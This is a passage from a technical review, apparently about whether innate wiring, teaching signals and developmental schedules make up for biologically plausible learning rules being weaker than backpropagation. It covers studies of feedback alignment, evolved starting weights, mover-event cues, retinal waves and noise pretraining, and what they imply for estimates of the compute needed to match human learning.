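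Both rules were sensitive to the size of the starting weights in three tasks based on neuroscience experiments on memory and decisions. Networks that began with small weights had exponents further from 0, so training had to change them more. Liu and colleagues then gave the e-prop networks 100 rounds of preparation, which used only local information to move the exponents toward 0. This improved learning, especially when the starting weights were poorly sized.

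The main experiment tests e-prop and backpropagation with good and bad starts. Both rules benefit from a good start, but Liu and colleagues don't calculate whether e-prop benefits more. Their test of the preparation doesn't settle this either, because they used only e-prop, and earlier research had found that the preparation helps backpropagation too. Like the shuffled weights in Shuvaev and colleagues' control experiment, a well-chosen weight size is probably a prior that helps many kinds of learners.

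Another simple prior would be to start with forward weights that agree with the feedback weights. Feedback alignment is slow partly because this agreement has to develop during learning. *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* (2023) compared three starts: random weights, random weights with the same signs as the feedback weights, and weights identical to the feedback weights apart from their scale. The matched starts brought the updates closer to the gradient, but closer agreement could also reduce accuracy.

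One possible reason is that the forward weights determine both how well the error signals work and which features of the input the hidden neurons detect. Copying the feedback weights improves the error signals but may harm feature detection. An inherited start can therefore correct the direction of a rule's updates and still leave the network worse at its task.

### Wiring that shortens the path of an error

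Random feedback distorts the error a little more with each layer it passes through. Wiring can reduce this problem by giving errors a shorter route. Im, Patil and Branson (2020), in *Are skip connections necessary for biologically plausible learning rules?*, trained networks on handwritten digits using backpropagation, feedback alignment and target propagation. They tested each rule with and without extra connections from every layer directly to all later layers.

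Without the shortcuts, all three rules lost accuracy as the networks became deeper. With the shortcuts, accuracy stayed about the same in networks of up to ten layers, and the two approximate rules performed about as well as backpropagation. The shortcuts also made all three rules much less sensitive to the learning rate and to when training stopped. This lower sensitivity could be valuable to a brain, because nobody tunes its settings for each new task.

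Im and colleagues' experiment tests all four combinations of learning rule and starting wiring, and the wiring seems to make up for a weaker rule. The instruction to connect each layer to every later one would take up almost no room in a genome. The cortex also has some connections that skip layers, though far fewer than these networks have.

The evidence is still weak. The task is so easy that rules of different quality can all score near the maximum, and the researchers compared final accuracy instead of the number of steps. Backpropagation also gained from the shortcuts, because exact gradients tend to fade in deep networks. Engineers designed the wiring, so the experiment shows that a prior of this kind could help but not that an evolutionary search would find it.

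Approximate rules came closest to matching backpropagation on ImageNet in ResNets, which also have shortcuts. But one rule still fell behind in the deepest ResNets, so shortcuts alone can't be enough for every rule.

Real cortical wiring may also help. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) gave recurrent networks priors taken from the mouse cortex and found that they changed both the start and the later course of learning. Anatomy alone did not fully determine the networks' activity, and data on which neurons are active together provided the decisive constraint. The mouse's experience may have shaped these data, so they are not a pure measure of what it inherited. Training networks with these priors under both an exact and an approximate learning rule would directly test whether the priors make up for a weaker rule.

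### Repairing the rule instead

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's outer loop chose starting weights and learning rates together. In *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways*, Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023) object that this makes it unclear how much of the improvement comes from the starting weights and how much from the learning rule. They gave the network new random weights at the beginning of every lifetime, so their outer loop could improve only the rule.

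Each network had five layers and learned from 250 images, one at a time. Backpropagation reached about 70% accuracy and ordinary feedback alignment about 25%, even though the outer loop had found the best learning rate for each. The researchers then let the outer loop combine ten possible terms into one rule, with a penalty that favored using fewer of them. After about 300 lifetimes, the combined rule came close to backpropagation. Three terms did nearly all the work:

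- The first is the ordinary feedback alignment change, which multiplies the receiving neuron's error by the sending neuron's activity.
- The second multiplies the receiving neuron's error by the sending neuron's error.
- The third is Oja's rule.

The second term works because the sending layer's error is the receiving layer's error after passing through the feedback weights. Multiplying the two errors and averaging over many examples gives a pattern proportional to the feedback weights. Adding this pattern to the forward weights brings them into agreement with the feedback weights. Ordinary feedback alignment produces the same agreement indirectly and therefore more slowly.

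In a three-layer network, adding this term to every layer reduced the angle between the error signal and backpropagation's from 82° to 28° in the last hidden layer. That raises the alignment from 0.14 to 0.88. By the earlier formula, a layer trained with such signals would need very roughly 1.3 times as many steps as backpropagation, rather than 50 times.

Oja's rule helps mainly by making the neurons in a layer respond to different features of the input instead of duplicating each other. It hardly improves the error signals, but it gives the output layer better features to learn from, even if the errors that reach the hidden layers are poor.

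A better learning rule removes the weakness instead of compensating for it. Suppose the approximate rule in the invented example improves until it needs 110 steps from a random start instead of 1,000. The gap with backpropagation almost disappears without any useful inherited weights or wiring, so a good start has almost nothing left to make up for. Evolution would be responsible in either case, but if it improved the rule, lifetime compute is more likely to understate the compute needed to match human learning, because backpropagation has almost no advantage to offset its lack of innate wiring.

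Repairing the rule may also be easier for evolution than providing a detailed start. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum's rule has three adjustable numbers shared by all synapses, while a detailed start needs at least one number per synapse. However, the rule requires each neuron to represent both its activity and its error, and their main test covers only the first few hundred examples of learning. A follow-up, *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024), again used random starts and found learned rules that can outperform backpropagation after 100 training images, so following the gradient exactly isn't necessarily the best way to learn from so little data.

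Some searches vary both the wiring and the learning rule. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi (2025), in *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules*, used a search to select the operation for each part of an image network and the approximate rule that trains it. Most of the available rules were versions of feedback alignment, and several copied the signs of the forward weights but not their sizes. The best network reached 95.16% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.8% for a standard 56-layer ResNet trained with one of the sign-copying rules.

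The same design reached 60.51% on ImageNet without a new search, so the benefit wasn't limited to the images used to find the design. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi attribute part of the improvement to using different rules in different layers, which repairs the learning rules rather than compensating for them. Better wiring may account for some of the rest, but it counts as compensation only if it helps the approximate rules more than it helps backpropagation. In some conditions, the networks surpassed comparable ones trained with backpropagation, but a fair test would give backpropagation its own search over the same operations.

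### Evolving a network that learns fast

In most of these experiments, the outer loop follows gradients, which natural selection can't do. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) uses mutation and selection instead. Each network in a population trains briefly by backpropagation, and its fitness is its performance afterward. The fittest networks become parents, but their offspring inherit their parents' weights from before training, with random noise added. As in nature, learning affects which individuals reproduce but doesn't directly change what their offspring inherit.

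In the first results, the evolved networks kept a pole upright for about 5 time steps after 2,000 generations on a pole-balancing task, no better than untrained networks. Ordinary backpropagation and ordinary evolution both produced networks that reached the maximum of 1,000 steps. However, the evolved networks' choices between left and right agreed with those of the successful networks more often than chance, which suggested that evolution had prepared them for something.

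Evolution helped on a second task, in which networks had to learn the attributes of a set of plants and animals. An ordinary network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target, but a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed only 148. Before this final training, the evolved network performed no better than at the start of evolution. Ordinary networks first learn to separate plants from animals and only later birds from fish, while the evolved networks learned the distinctions at every level at once.

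Both figures come from networks trained by backpropagation, so they fill the two backpropagation cells but none of the approximate ones. They suggest that an evolved start can make backpropagation about 11 times faster, which would support the claim that lifetime compute is too low an estimate. They don't show whether a weaker rule would gain more or less from the same start.

In the public reviews that eLife published with *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, reviewers question what selection contributed. One suggests that the method may amount to many short rounds of ordinary training in a row, and asks for a control in which a network trains briefly, receives random noise and repeats the cycle without selection. If that network later learned as fast as the evolved one, the speedup wouldn't be evidence about evolution.

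Taken literally, the chaining explanation conflicts with the method Midler and Pan Vazquez describe, because the offspring don't inherit the trained weights. A control without selection is still necessary, because random mutations accumulate over generations, and Liu and colleagues' results show that the size of the starting weights can affect learning speed by itself. After 4,000 equal, independent mutations, the typical total change in a weight is about 63 times as large as a single mutation. Choosing the parents at random, while keeping everything else the same, would show how much of the speedup comes from these accumulated mutations.

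The second reviewer suggests why the learning order was unusual. Evolution may have made the network's responses to all the items distinct from one another without organizing them into categories. Attaching the right attributes to well-separated items is easy, so the final training would be fast and wouldn't need to proceed from broad categories to narrow ones. If so, the evolved network inherited a good way to memorize a small collection, which might not help with larger problems.

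The reviewers also question the use of a single task, since evolution prepares animals for many, and ask how much the results depend on settings such as the amount of training in each generation. The second reviewer adds that the method isn't new. Hinton and Nowlan's model already handled inheritance the same way, and later researchers evolved starting weights for networks that learn by gradient descent. The speedup is still real, but the missing controls leave its cause uncertain.

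### The missing experiment

| Study | Backpropagation, random start | Backpropagation, innate start | Approximate rule, random start | Approximate rule, innate start | Source of the innate start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar | No | Yes | No | Yes | Outer loop that uses backpropagation |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Weight size only | Yes | Weight size only | Chosen by the researchers |
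| Im and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shortcuts designed by hand |
| Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum | Yes | No | Yes | No | None, because the outer loop changes the rule |
| Midler and Pan Vazquez | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mutation and selection |

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to fill all four cells with starts found by an evolutionary search. The available results can't simply be combined either, because Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum used different rules, tasks and networks from Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar. Putting the first pair's 25% and 70% next to the second pair's nearly equal errors would suggest that a large gap had closed, but the change could come from those differences.

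Many studies of evolved networks have no backpropagation control. In *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), evolved chess-playing networks that adjust their weights during a game by a reward-based rule are compared with networks whose learning is switched off. This comparison can show that learning helps an evolved network, but not that the evolved start makes up for a weak learning rule. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) evolves the wiring, starts the weights at random, and then trains them with local rules and a reward. Adding backpropagation to either experiment would be fairly simple if the task had a differentiable error.

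Outer loops that rely on backpropagation cause a different problem. They calculate how every starting weight affects performance at the end of a lifetime, while natural selection depends only on which individuals reproduce. The starting weights they find therefore show what inheritance could do rather than what evolution did. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) defends the comparison with evolution as a useful analogy and notes that evolutionary search has also trained the slowly changing weights of similar networks. The gradient is therefore not always essential, but an evolutionary search over large networks would take far more compute.

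Small tasks add to the uncertainty. In an extreme case, *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) evolved networks with local rules to learn the four possible functions of one binary input: always output 0, always output 1, copy the input, or reverse it. Its success shows that selection can produce a network that learns, but gives little idea of what would happen on problems like ImageNet, where approximate rules have fallen furthest behind.

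The similarity between the tasks in the two loops matters even more. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar tested their networks on new characters and curves, and Levine and colleagues on new items, but the kind of problem stayed the same. When the initial wiring already contains most of the answer, any two learning rules will perform similarly because little remains to learn. People also learn to read and do algebra, which evolution never selected for directly. Experiments should therefore measure the gap between learning rules on tasks increasingly different from those in the outer loop. If the gap returns on less familiar tasks, innate wiring would be a much better explanation of how people learn to walk or recognize faces than of how they learn algebra.

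*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work from 2022 by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities that different types of neuron connect. This compact description was enough to give networks of spiking neurons some innate abilities, including control of movement. The 2025 paper proposes extending the approach to connections between brain areas, then letting synapses learn after the circuit has formed. This comes close to testing whether innate wiring makes up for a weak learning rule. To test that directly, researchers could train these circuits and randomly wired ones of the same size, using both a local rule and backpropagation, and count the steps each combination needs on tasks not used in the evolutionary search.

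## Innate circuits that supply teaching signals

Evolution can also help a learning rule by building innate circuits that supply training signals to other parts of the brain. One circuit might label a pattern as a probable face, and another might reward a useful action. Neurons near such a circuit get their own target, so an error crosses fewer layers to reach them. This should help approximate rules more than backpropagation, because they tend to lose accuracy at every layer and backpropagation doesn't.

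### A target halfway through the network

As a made-up example, suppose a network has ten layers, and an approximate rule's alignment falls by a factor of 0.8 with each layer that an error passes through. The alignment is 1 at layer 10, the output layer, and 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, at layer 1. Progress per step scales with the square of the alignment, so layer 1 needs about 56 times as many steps as it would under backpropagation.

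If an innate circuit gives layer 5 a correct target, layers 1 to 5 learn from that target, and layers 6 to 10 still learn from the output.

| Layer | Alignment, output target only | Steps relative to backpropagation | Alignment, extra target at layer 5 | Steps relative to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.41 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 56 | 0.41 | 6 |

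Backpropagation has an alignment of 1 in every layer with or without the extra target, so the target narrows the gap between backpropagation and the approximate rule. The network as a whole gains less than layer 1 does. If all ten layers matter equally and each takes its own best step, the target reduces the number of steps the approximate rule needs from 3.6 times backpropagation's to twice backpropagation's.

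A real innate target would be crude. If the target at layer 5 had an alignment of only 0.6 with what the final task requires, layer 5 would still improve from 0.33 to 0.6. If the target's errors were also unrelated to the rule's own errors, layer 1 would reach 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.25, and would need 17 times as many steps as backpropagation instead of 56 times as many. The same target would make backpropagation worse, because backpropagation's signal to layer 5 is already exact. A target with an alignment below 0.33 would make even the approximate rule worse.

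The example also assumes that the output has a target. Babies often have none, since nobody tells them which patches of light are hands. Backpropagation needs an error to send back, so when there is no target, an innate label would help both rules.

### Faces

Simple face-like patterns attract babies from birth. Morton and Johnson proposed that a circuit below the cortex turns a newborn's eyes toward anything that looks roughly like a face, and that the cortex then learns about faces from the views this provides.

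Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, suggest a more direct role for such a circuit. A crude detector might respond to two dots above a line, and its response could train a cortical area to detect faces. The area could later learn to tell expressions apart, using error signals from regions that process social rewards.

The two proposals affect credit assignment differently. Morton and Johnson's circuit mainly changes the training data, and more faces in the data would help any learning rule. A detector that trains a cortical area also gives that area a local target, so the error signal has a shorter path to travel. Babies' preference for faces is evidence that an innate circuit draws their attention to faces, but it doesn't show whether the circuit only changes the training data or also supplies a target.

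Early experience seems to matter for face recognition. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following*, a study of people who gained their sight late, cites research on people born with cataracts. Some were treated as early as four months after birth but still had permanent difficulty judging the spacing between facial features. An innate preference for faces is evidently not enough without clear images to learn from at the right age.

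### Learning about hands from objects that move

*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) provides the most detailed working example. Infants learn to recognize hands within months, although hands are small, change shape constantly and rarely stand out in a scene. Ullman and colleagues gave a computer model one simple bias, to notice "mover events", in which something moving makes something else move.

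The model divides each video frame into small square cells. It records a mover event when a cell has been still for two seconds, motion enters and leaves it within a second, and the cell is then still again but looks different. A hand picking up a cup produces this pattern, but a person walking past does not. The model can detect these events from local motion and change alone, without recognizing any objects.

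Training and testing used about 65 minutes of video. The model took 2,500 image patches around mover events as examples of hands and 2,500 nearby patches as examples of everything else. About 65% of the first group really contained hands. Other cues did much worse:

| Cue | Share of 2,500 candidate patches that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| General-purpose object detector | 0.2% |
| Visual prominence | 0.5% |
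| Image features typical of people | 1.8% |
| Any motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

A standard classifier trained on the mover patches was right 97% of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands. It could be more accurate than its training labels because the mislabeled patches had little in common, while the hands resembled one another. It missed most hands because mover events mainly show hands grasping.

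The model then learned to detect more hands in two ways. It followed each detected hand for up to two seconds and added the new shapes to its examples. It also learned to find hands from the surrounding body, by tracing a path from the face through other body parts. If a hand had an unfamiliar shape but the arm was in a familiar position, the model used the body to find the hand and learned the new shape. It could also use a familiar hand shape to find the hand and learn a new arm position. After three rounds, the detector performed nearly as well as one trained on human labels.

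Seeing one's own hands was a much less useful source of examples. At the point where the mover-trained detector was right 97% of the time, a detector trained on first-person video was right about 15% of the time.

The model also used mover events to learn to tell where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the model took an image of the face at the start of each event and labeled it with the direction from the face to the object. To estimate where a new face was looking, it averaged the direction labels of the ten most similar stored faces. Its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same images. The model needed a working face detector from the start, so each innate ability made later learning easier.

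The study shows that a simple innate cue can replace thousands of labels. It doesn't test whether the cue makes up for a weak learning rule, because the model has no deep network. Neither its classifiers nor its search for similar faces sends errors back through many layers.

### Does the same signal teach children?

*Gaze following requires early visual experience* (Zohary, Harari and colleagues, 2022) looked for evidence of this mechanism in 19 Ethiopian children who had had dense cataracts since infancy and received surgery at an average age of 11. Before surgery, they could see roughly which way a head was turned but not where the eyes pointed. Afterward, most could see both.

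In one test, a face on a screen turned its head or moved its eyes to one side, and a balloon then appeared on that side or the other. The children had to touch the balloon as quickly as possible. They were about 60 milliseconds faster when the head turned toward the balloon than when it turned away. For eye movements, the difference was only 1.5 milliseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. Children with normal sight were 52 milliseconds faster when the eyes moved toward the balloon, even though the researchers had blurred the images shown to them.

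Poor eyesight alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Zohary and colleagues suggest that the mechanism by which infants learn about gaze no longer works later in childhood. They also found that the treated children looked at other people's eyes less than the comparison group did. A child who isn't attending to the eyes can't learn from a mover event what they indicate. But the sample is small, and years of near blindness affect much more than one teaching signal.

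Infants may also learn to follow gaze through social reinforcement. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learned this way. So although Ullman's model shows that mover events could teach gaze following, they may not be necessary.

Zohary and colleagues also used mover events to train a 50-layer ResNet. It learned to estimate gaze direction about as well as people do, even from images blurrier than what the children saw before surgery. An innate teaching signal therefore also helps a deep network that learns by backpropagation, and engineers can copy the signal with a short program.

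### Evolving the teacher

Ullman and colleagues designed their cue by hand, whereas Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had evolution find the teaching signal. Creatures lived, reproduced and died in a simulated world, with natural selection as the only outside feedback.

Each creature inherited two networks. One rated how good the creature's current situation was, using weights that evolution had set and that stayed fixed for life. The other chose the creature's actions and could learn. When an action led to a situation with a higher rating, the creature became more likely to repeat it.

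A creature that is born rating nearness to food highly can learn to approach food from any direction. Without learning, it would have to inherit the right move for every situation. Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together produced surviving populations more successfully than either did alone.

But the ratings have to be right, because a creature that inherits a high rating for being near predators will learn to approach them. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, therefore argue that a system for judging actions must evolve along with the behavior it judges. They give the example of pain, which teaches an animal to avoid many of the things that injure it.

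These simulations compare creatures that learn with creatures that do not, rather than comparing different learning rules. Ackley and Littman's creatures learned by a version of backpropagation adapted to rewards. The result supports the idea that evolution can supply a useful objective, but it does not estimate how much a weaker rule would gain from one.

### Many cost functions

Engineers often train a whole network on one cost function, which measures the network's error. Marblestone and colleagues propose that evolution gave the brain many cost functions, which differ between areas and change with age. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces errors in predicting what the eyes will see. A visual area might first learn simple contrasts and later faces.

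The argument starts from the scarcity of labels in childhood. A general-purpose algorithm that only looks for patterns in raw sensation would not necessarily learn what a person needs, or learn it in a useful order. A series of innate cost functions could direct the learning. For example, a duckling first memorizes what its parent looks like, and this memory then provides goals that help it learn other skills, such as finding food.

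Separating the cost functions from the learning algorithm would also make it easier for evolution to improve learning. A better algorithm would improve every brain area that used it, and a change to one area's cost function would not affect the others. A cost function can also take much less information to specify than the skill it teaches, as the four-part test for mover events shows.

Marblestone and colleagues' first hypothesis is that the brain has efficient ways to assign credit across many layers. They allow that some circuits avoid this by using local learning, but argue that local learning can't account for everything the brain does. On their view, evolution supplied both a strong learning algorithm and good objectives in the form of these cost functions. Lifetime compute would then underestimate the compute needed to match human learning, even though the objectives aren't making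 up for a weak learning rule.

Marblestone makes a similar argument in "The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience," his later essay for Asterisk. He divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two. He expects neuroscience to contribute most to the third.

### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

The essay draws heavily on Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex and the other regions that he thinks learn from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It produces reflexes and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

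The steering subsystem does its own sensory processing. For example, the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, quickly detects motion, faces and threats. It can therefore help train the visual cortex before the cortex can recognize these things itself.

Byrnes also has to explain how innate circuits can respond to ideas that evolution never encountered. People feel shame in front of a scientist they admire, but no innate circuit can contain the concept of a scientist. His answer is a set of learned predictors called Thought Assessors. Laughter shows how they would work:

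1. Someone tickles a baby. Innate circuits detect a hint of danger but no serious threat, and they trigger laughter.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict the laughter.
3. Connections that improve the prediction stay strong, and the others weaken.
4. Years later, the Thought Assessor responds to a joke, because the joke activates learned patterns that have come to predict laughter.

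Each Thought Assessor has its own target, since the innate response shows whether its prediction was right. It works like the output layer of a network, where credit assignment is easy, so even a simple learning rule could train it. But it can only use patterns the cortex already represents. The cortex still has to learn what a joke is, and that may require error signals to pass through many layers.

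Several findings fit Byrnes's division. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed design there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning center. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to or further from the tutor's song.

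The cell types are only indirect evidence, because those regions also control breathing, body temperature and many reflexes, which might require many specialized cells too. The fly and songbird results are more direct, but they come from small systems with narrow tasks. Marblestone describes the theory as far from validated in its details, and says that testing it properly might require large brain-mapping projects.

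In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes illustrates the importance of the reward function with MuZero, a program that learns to play games from rewards. If its reward were always zero, he says, it would produce random actions forever, however good its learning algorithm was. This is a strong argument that a learner needs an objective, but it applies equally to good and bad learning rules, so it doesn't imply that objectives make up for a bad learning rule.

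### Can local targets replace long-range errors?

Machine-learning researchers have tried giving each layer its own target and blocking all error signals between layers. Usually, they train each layer together with a small temporary network that classifies the image from that layer's output.

In 2019, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon trained an 11-layer network on ImageNet one layer at a time and matched the accuracy of ordinary backpropagation on the same design. Their best results still relied on backpropagation over short distances, because the temporary networks had layers of their own. Errors also travel only a few layers in the invented ten-layer example.

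Other results are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues reported in 2021 that an early layer trained this way tends to keep only what helps it classify the image immediately, and discards information that later layers could have used. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, removes the backward pass and trains each layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. Hinton found that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did less well on new examples in several small problems.

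Target propagation also gives each layer a target, but it did very badly on ImageNet. Local targets help only if they are good. The methods that came closest to backpropagation gave every layer the correct label for every image, and no animal has anything like that. Innate circuits could provide targets for faces, hands or food, but it is hard to see how they could provide them for every layer of the cortex or for a subject like algebra.

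### Knowing what to learn and knowing how

Innate teaching signals can help a weak learning rule most when it would otherwise learn from a single score. For example, with a million neurons and one score, perturbation learning is about a million times slower than backpropagation. If the neurons were split into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and each group had its own innate score, the slowdown would fall to about 1,000 times. Backpropagation would not benefit from the split, because it already gives each neuron its own error.

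Byrnes suggests that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of innate teaching signals. Even with 1,000, a brain of 10¹¹ neurons would have about 10⁸ neurons per signal, far too many for learning by trial and error. The groups of neurons trained by different signals would also have to be independent, or changes in one group would disturb the signals for the others. Innate signals could therefore make up for a weak learning rule in small circuits, but most of the cortex would still need error signals specific to each neuron.

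In other cases, an innate objective mainly determines what the brain learns. The mover cue gives any learner thousands of labels it would otherwise lack, and the 50-layer ResNet learned well from them using backpropagation. To measure how much such labels make up for a weaker learning rule, researchers could train one deep network with and without mover labels in its middle layers, under both backpropagation and feedback alignment. The studies of teaching signals described here don't make that comparison.

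The effect on compute depends on whether engineers know the teaching signal. They can add a known signal to training as an extra objective, called an auxiliary loss, which usually takes little extra compute. Detecting mover events, for example, takes only simple image processing, far less work than training a large network. If the brain's most useful teaching signals are similarly simple to compute, engineers who identify them can get much the same benefit with almost no extra FLOP, and the signals' absence from lifetime compute hardly matters. But the signals behind human social learning are mostly unknown, and a network without them needs labels or much more data to get the same guidance.

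## Developmental timing and curricula

Evolution also shapes the timing of development. Some circuits become active before the senses work, some brain areas mature before others, and a baby's experience changes as it learns to sit, crawl and walk. A rule about timing can be very short, so a schedule takes up little of the genome. But most experiments on schedules have used only backpropagation, so they can't show whether a schedule makes up for a weaker learning rule.

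### Activity before sight

Mice are born blind and open their eyes about 14 days after birth. Well before then, bursts of activity spread across the retina in waves. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages. The first runs from the sixteenth day of embryonic development to birth. The second lasts for about ten days after birth, with roughly one wave a minute, and the third has faster waves. The retina produces all of this activity by itself, and the waves help to organize connections further along the visual pathway, such as those that keep signals from the two eyes apart.

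*Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that, between days 8 and 11, the waves tend to cross a mouse's retina in the direction that a scene will later move across it when the mouse runs forward. When the researchers disrupted the retinal circuit responsible for this bias, neurons in the superior colliculus were later worse at detecting the direction of motion. The waves seem to give the mouse practice at seeing movement before it has seen anything.

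Later research complicates this, because some circuits need the waves and others apparently develop without them. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction* studied mice that are missing a receptor and therefore lack the early waves. Their retinas almost completely lost their selectivity for horizontal motion, while a lack of visual experience had little effect. But the waves these mice produced between days 9 and 11 still had the normal directional bias, so a missing bias can't explain the loss. Nobody knows how the earlier waves help. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* found that neither waves nor visual experience organizes the retina's responses to edges at different angles.

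Researchers have seen retinal waves in chicks, turtles, cats, rats and ferrets, according to *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*, but they still debate exactly what the waves do.

A very simple learning rule may be enough to benefit from retinal waves. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) applied slow feature analysis, which finds slowly changing features, to a model of retinal waves. It produced units that behave like complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge at a certain angle even if the edge moves slightly. The method needs no labels and no error from a later task. If the early visual system learns this way, weak credit assignment puts it at little disadvantage to backpropagation at this stage.

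### Training on noise first

*Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport* (Cheon, Lee and Paik, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether a prenatal phase helps a weaker learning rule. Its networks learned by feedback alignment and were trained on random inputs paired with random labels before any real images.

Nothing in this noise could teach a network to recognize an image. It can still bring the forward weights into agreement with the feedback weights, because the process behind that agreement doesn't depend on what the inputs mean. The simplest case has only two forward weights, like the one in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014), an early version of Lillicrap and colleagues' paper. Weight w₀ connects an input x to a hidden neuron, weight w connects the hidden neuron to the output, and the feedback weight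 is 1. If e is the error and η the learning rate, the two weights change by

Δw₀ = ηex

Δw = ηe(w₀x)

The change in w is always w₀ times the change in w₀, so with small steps w − ½w₀² stays constant. If w₀ moves away from zero in either direction, w rises and comes closer to agreeing in sign with the feedback weight.

Suppose the targets are random numbers that average zero, so the best output is always zero. If w starts at −0.5 and w₀ at 0.2, w has the opposite sign to the feedback weight, and the feedback pushes w₀ the wrong way. w₀ grows and w rises with it until they settle, with w at 0 and w₀ at about 1.02. If w starts at +0.5 instead, w₀ shrinks to 0 and w falls only to 0.48. Training on noise therefore removes the weights whose sign is opposite to the feedback's and barely changes the others. In a large set of such pairs, half starting at each value, the alignment between forward and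 feedback weights would rise from 0 to about 0.7.

Cheon and colleagues saw a similar change in a network with 100 hidden neurons. The angle between forward and feedback weights started near 90° and fell during noise training. The network could still learn from random labels that no label is more likely than any other. Its outputs were spread over a wide range before noise training and close to chance afterward.

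The noise had to come before the images. When the network trained on images first, the noise no longer moved its weights toward the feedback. We would expect this of a developmental schedule, in which the same experience helps at one age and not at another.

After noise training, the networks learned handwritten digits much faster than networks trained with ordinary feedback alignment. Cheon and colleagues describe the speed as comparable to backpropagation's, although their statistical test found a difference. They also trained networks of several depths until accuracy stopped improving. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small color pictures like CIFAR-10, but with 100 categories instead of ten.

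| Task and number of layers | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Feedback alignment after noise | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | 97.71% | 95.58% | 97.03% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers | 54.01% | 50.54% | 53.58% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 52.32% | 39.07% | 50.46% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100, 2 layers | 24.55% | 20.17% | 24.45% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 layers | 24.29% | 8.22% | 13.33% | 32% |

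This covers three of the four combinations of learning rule and starting point, leaving out backpropagation after noise training. Cheon and colleagues mention that noise can help backpropagation too, but leave the details for later work. Vyas, Kayabasi and colleagues also pretrain on noise in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Noise Pretraining for Implicit Neural Representations*, using networks that each represent a single signal, such as an image. So the benefit isn't specific to feedback alignment.

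It is probably much larger for feedback alignment, though. On CIFAR-10 with five layers, noise added 11 percentage points. An equal gain would take backpropagation to about 64%, far above its score at any depth in these experiments. The mechanism also favors the weaker rule, since backpropagation already sends errors through the correct weights and gains nothing from better agreement. In a control experiment, Cheon and colleagues skipped the noise and simply started the forward weights equal to the feedback weights. Feedback alignment then learned about as efficiently as backpropagation, which suggests that agreement accounts for most of the improvement. (An earlier comparison of matched starts found that closer agreement could also reduce accuracy, so this may depend on the network.)

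Noise training takes compute, but it can save more than it uses. The researchers trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 after noise phases equal in length to 2 to 50 passes through the data. In most cases, the noise phase and the later training together took less time than training on images alone.

Unlike most innate wiring, this kind of preparation isn't tied to particular tasks. The same noise-trained network adapted faster to digits, clothing and Japanese characters. Starting weights that evolution shaped for faces may do little for algebra, but weights that improve the error signals could help with any subject.

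### How far the noise result goes

On CIFAR-100, noise closed 98% of the gap with two layers, 74% with three, 41% with four and 32% with five. Cheon and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to poor agreement in the early layers. Depth also made backpropagation slightly worse in these networks, so deep credit assignment had no benefit on these tasks. All three methods used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them equally, but the advantage persisted when the researchers varied it.

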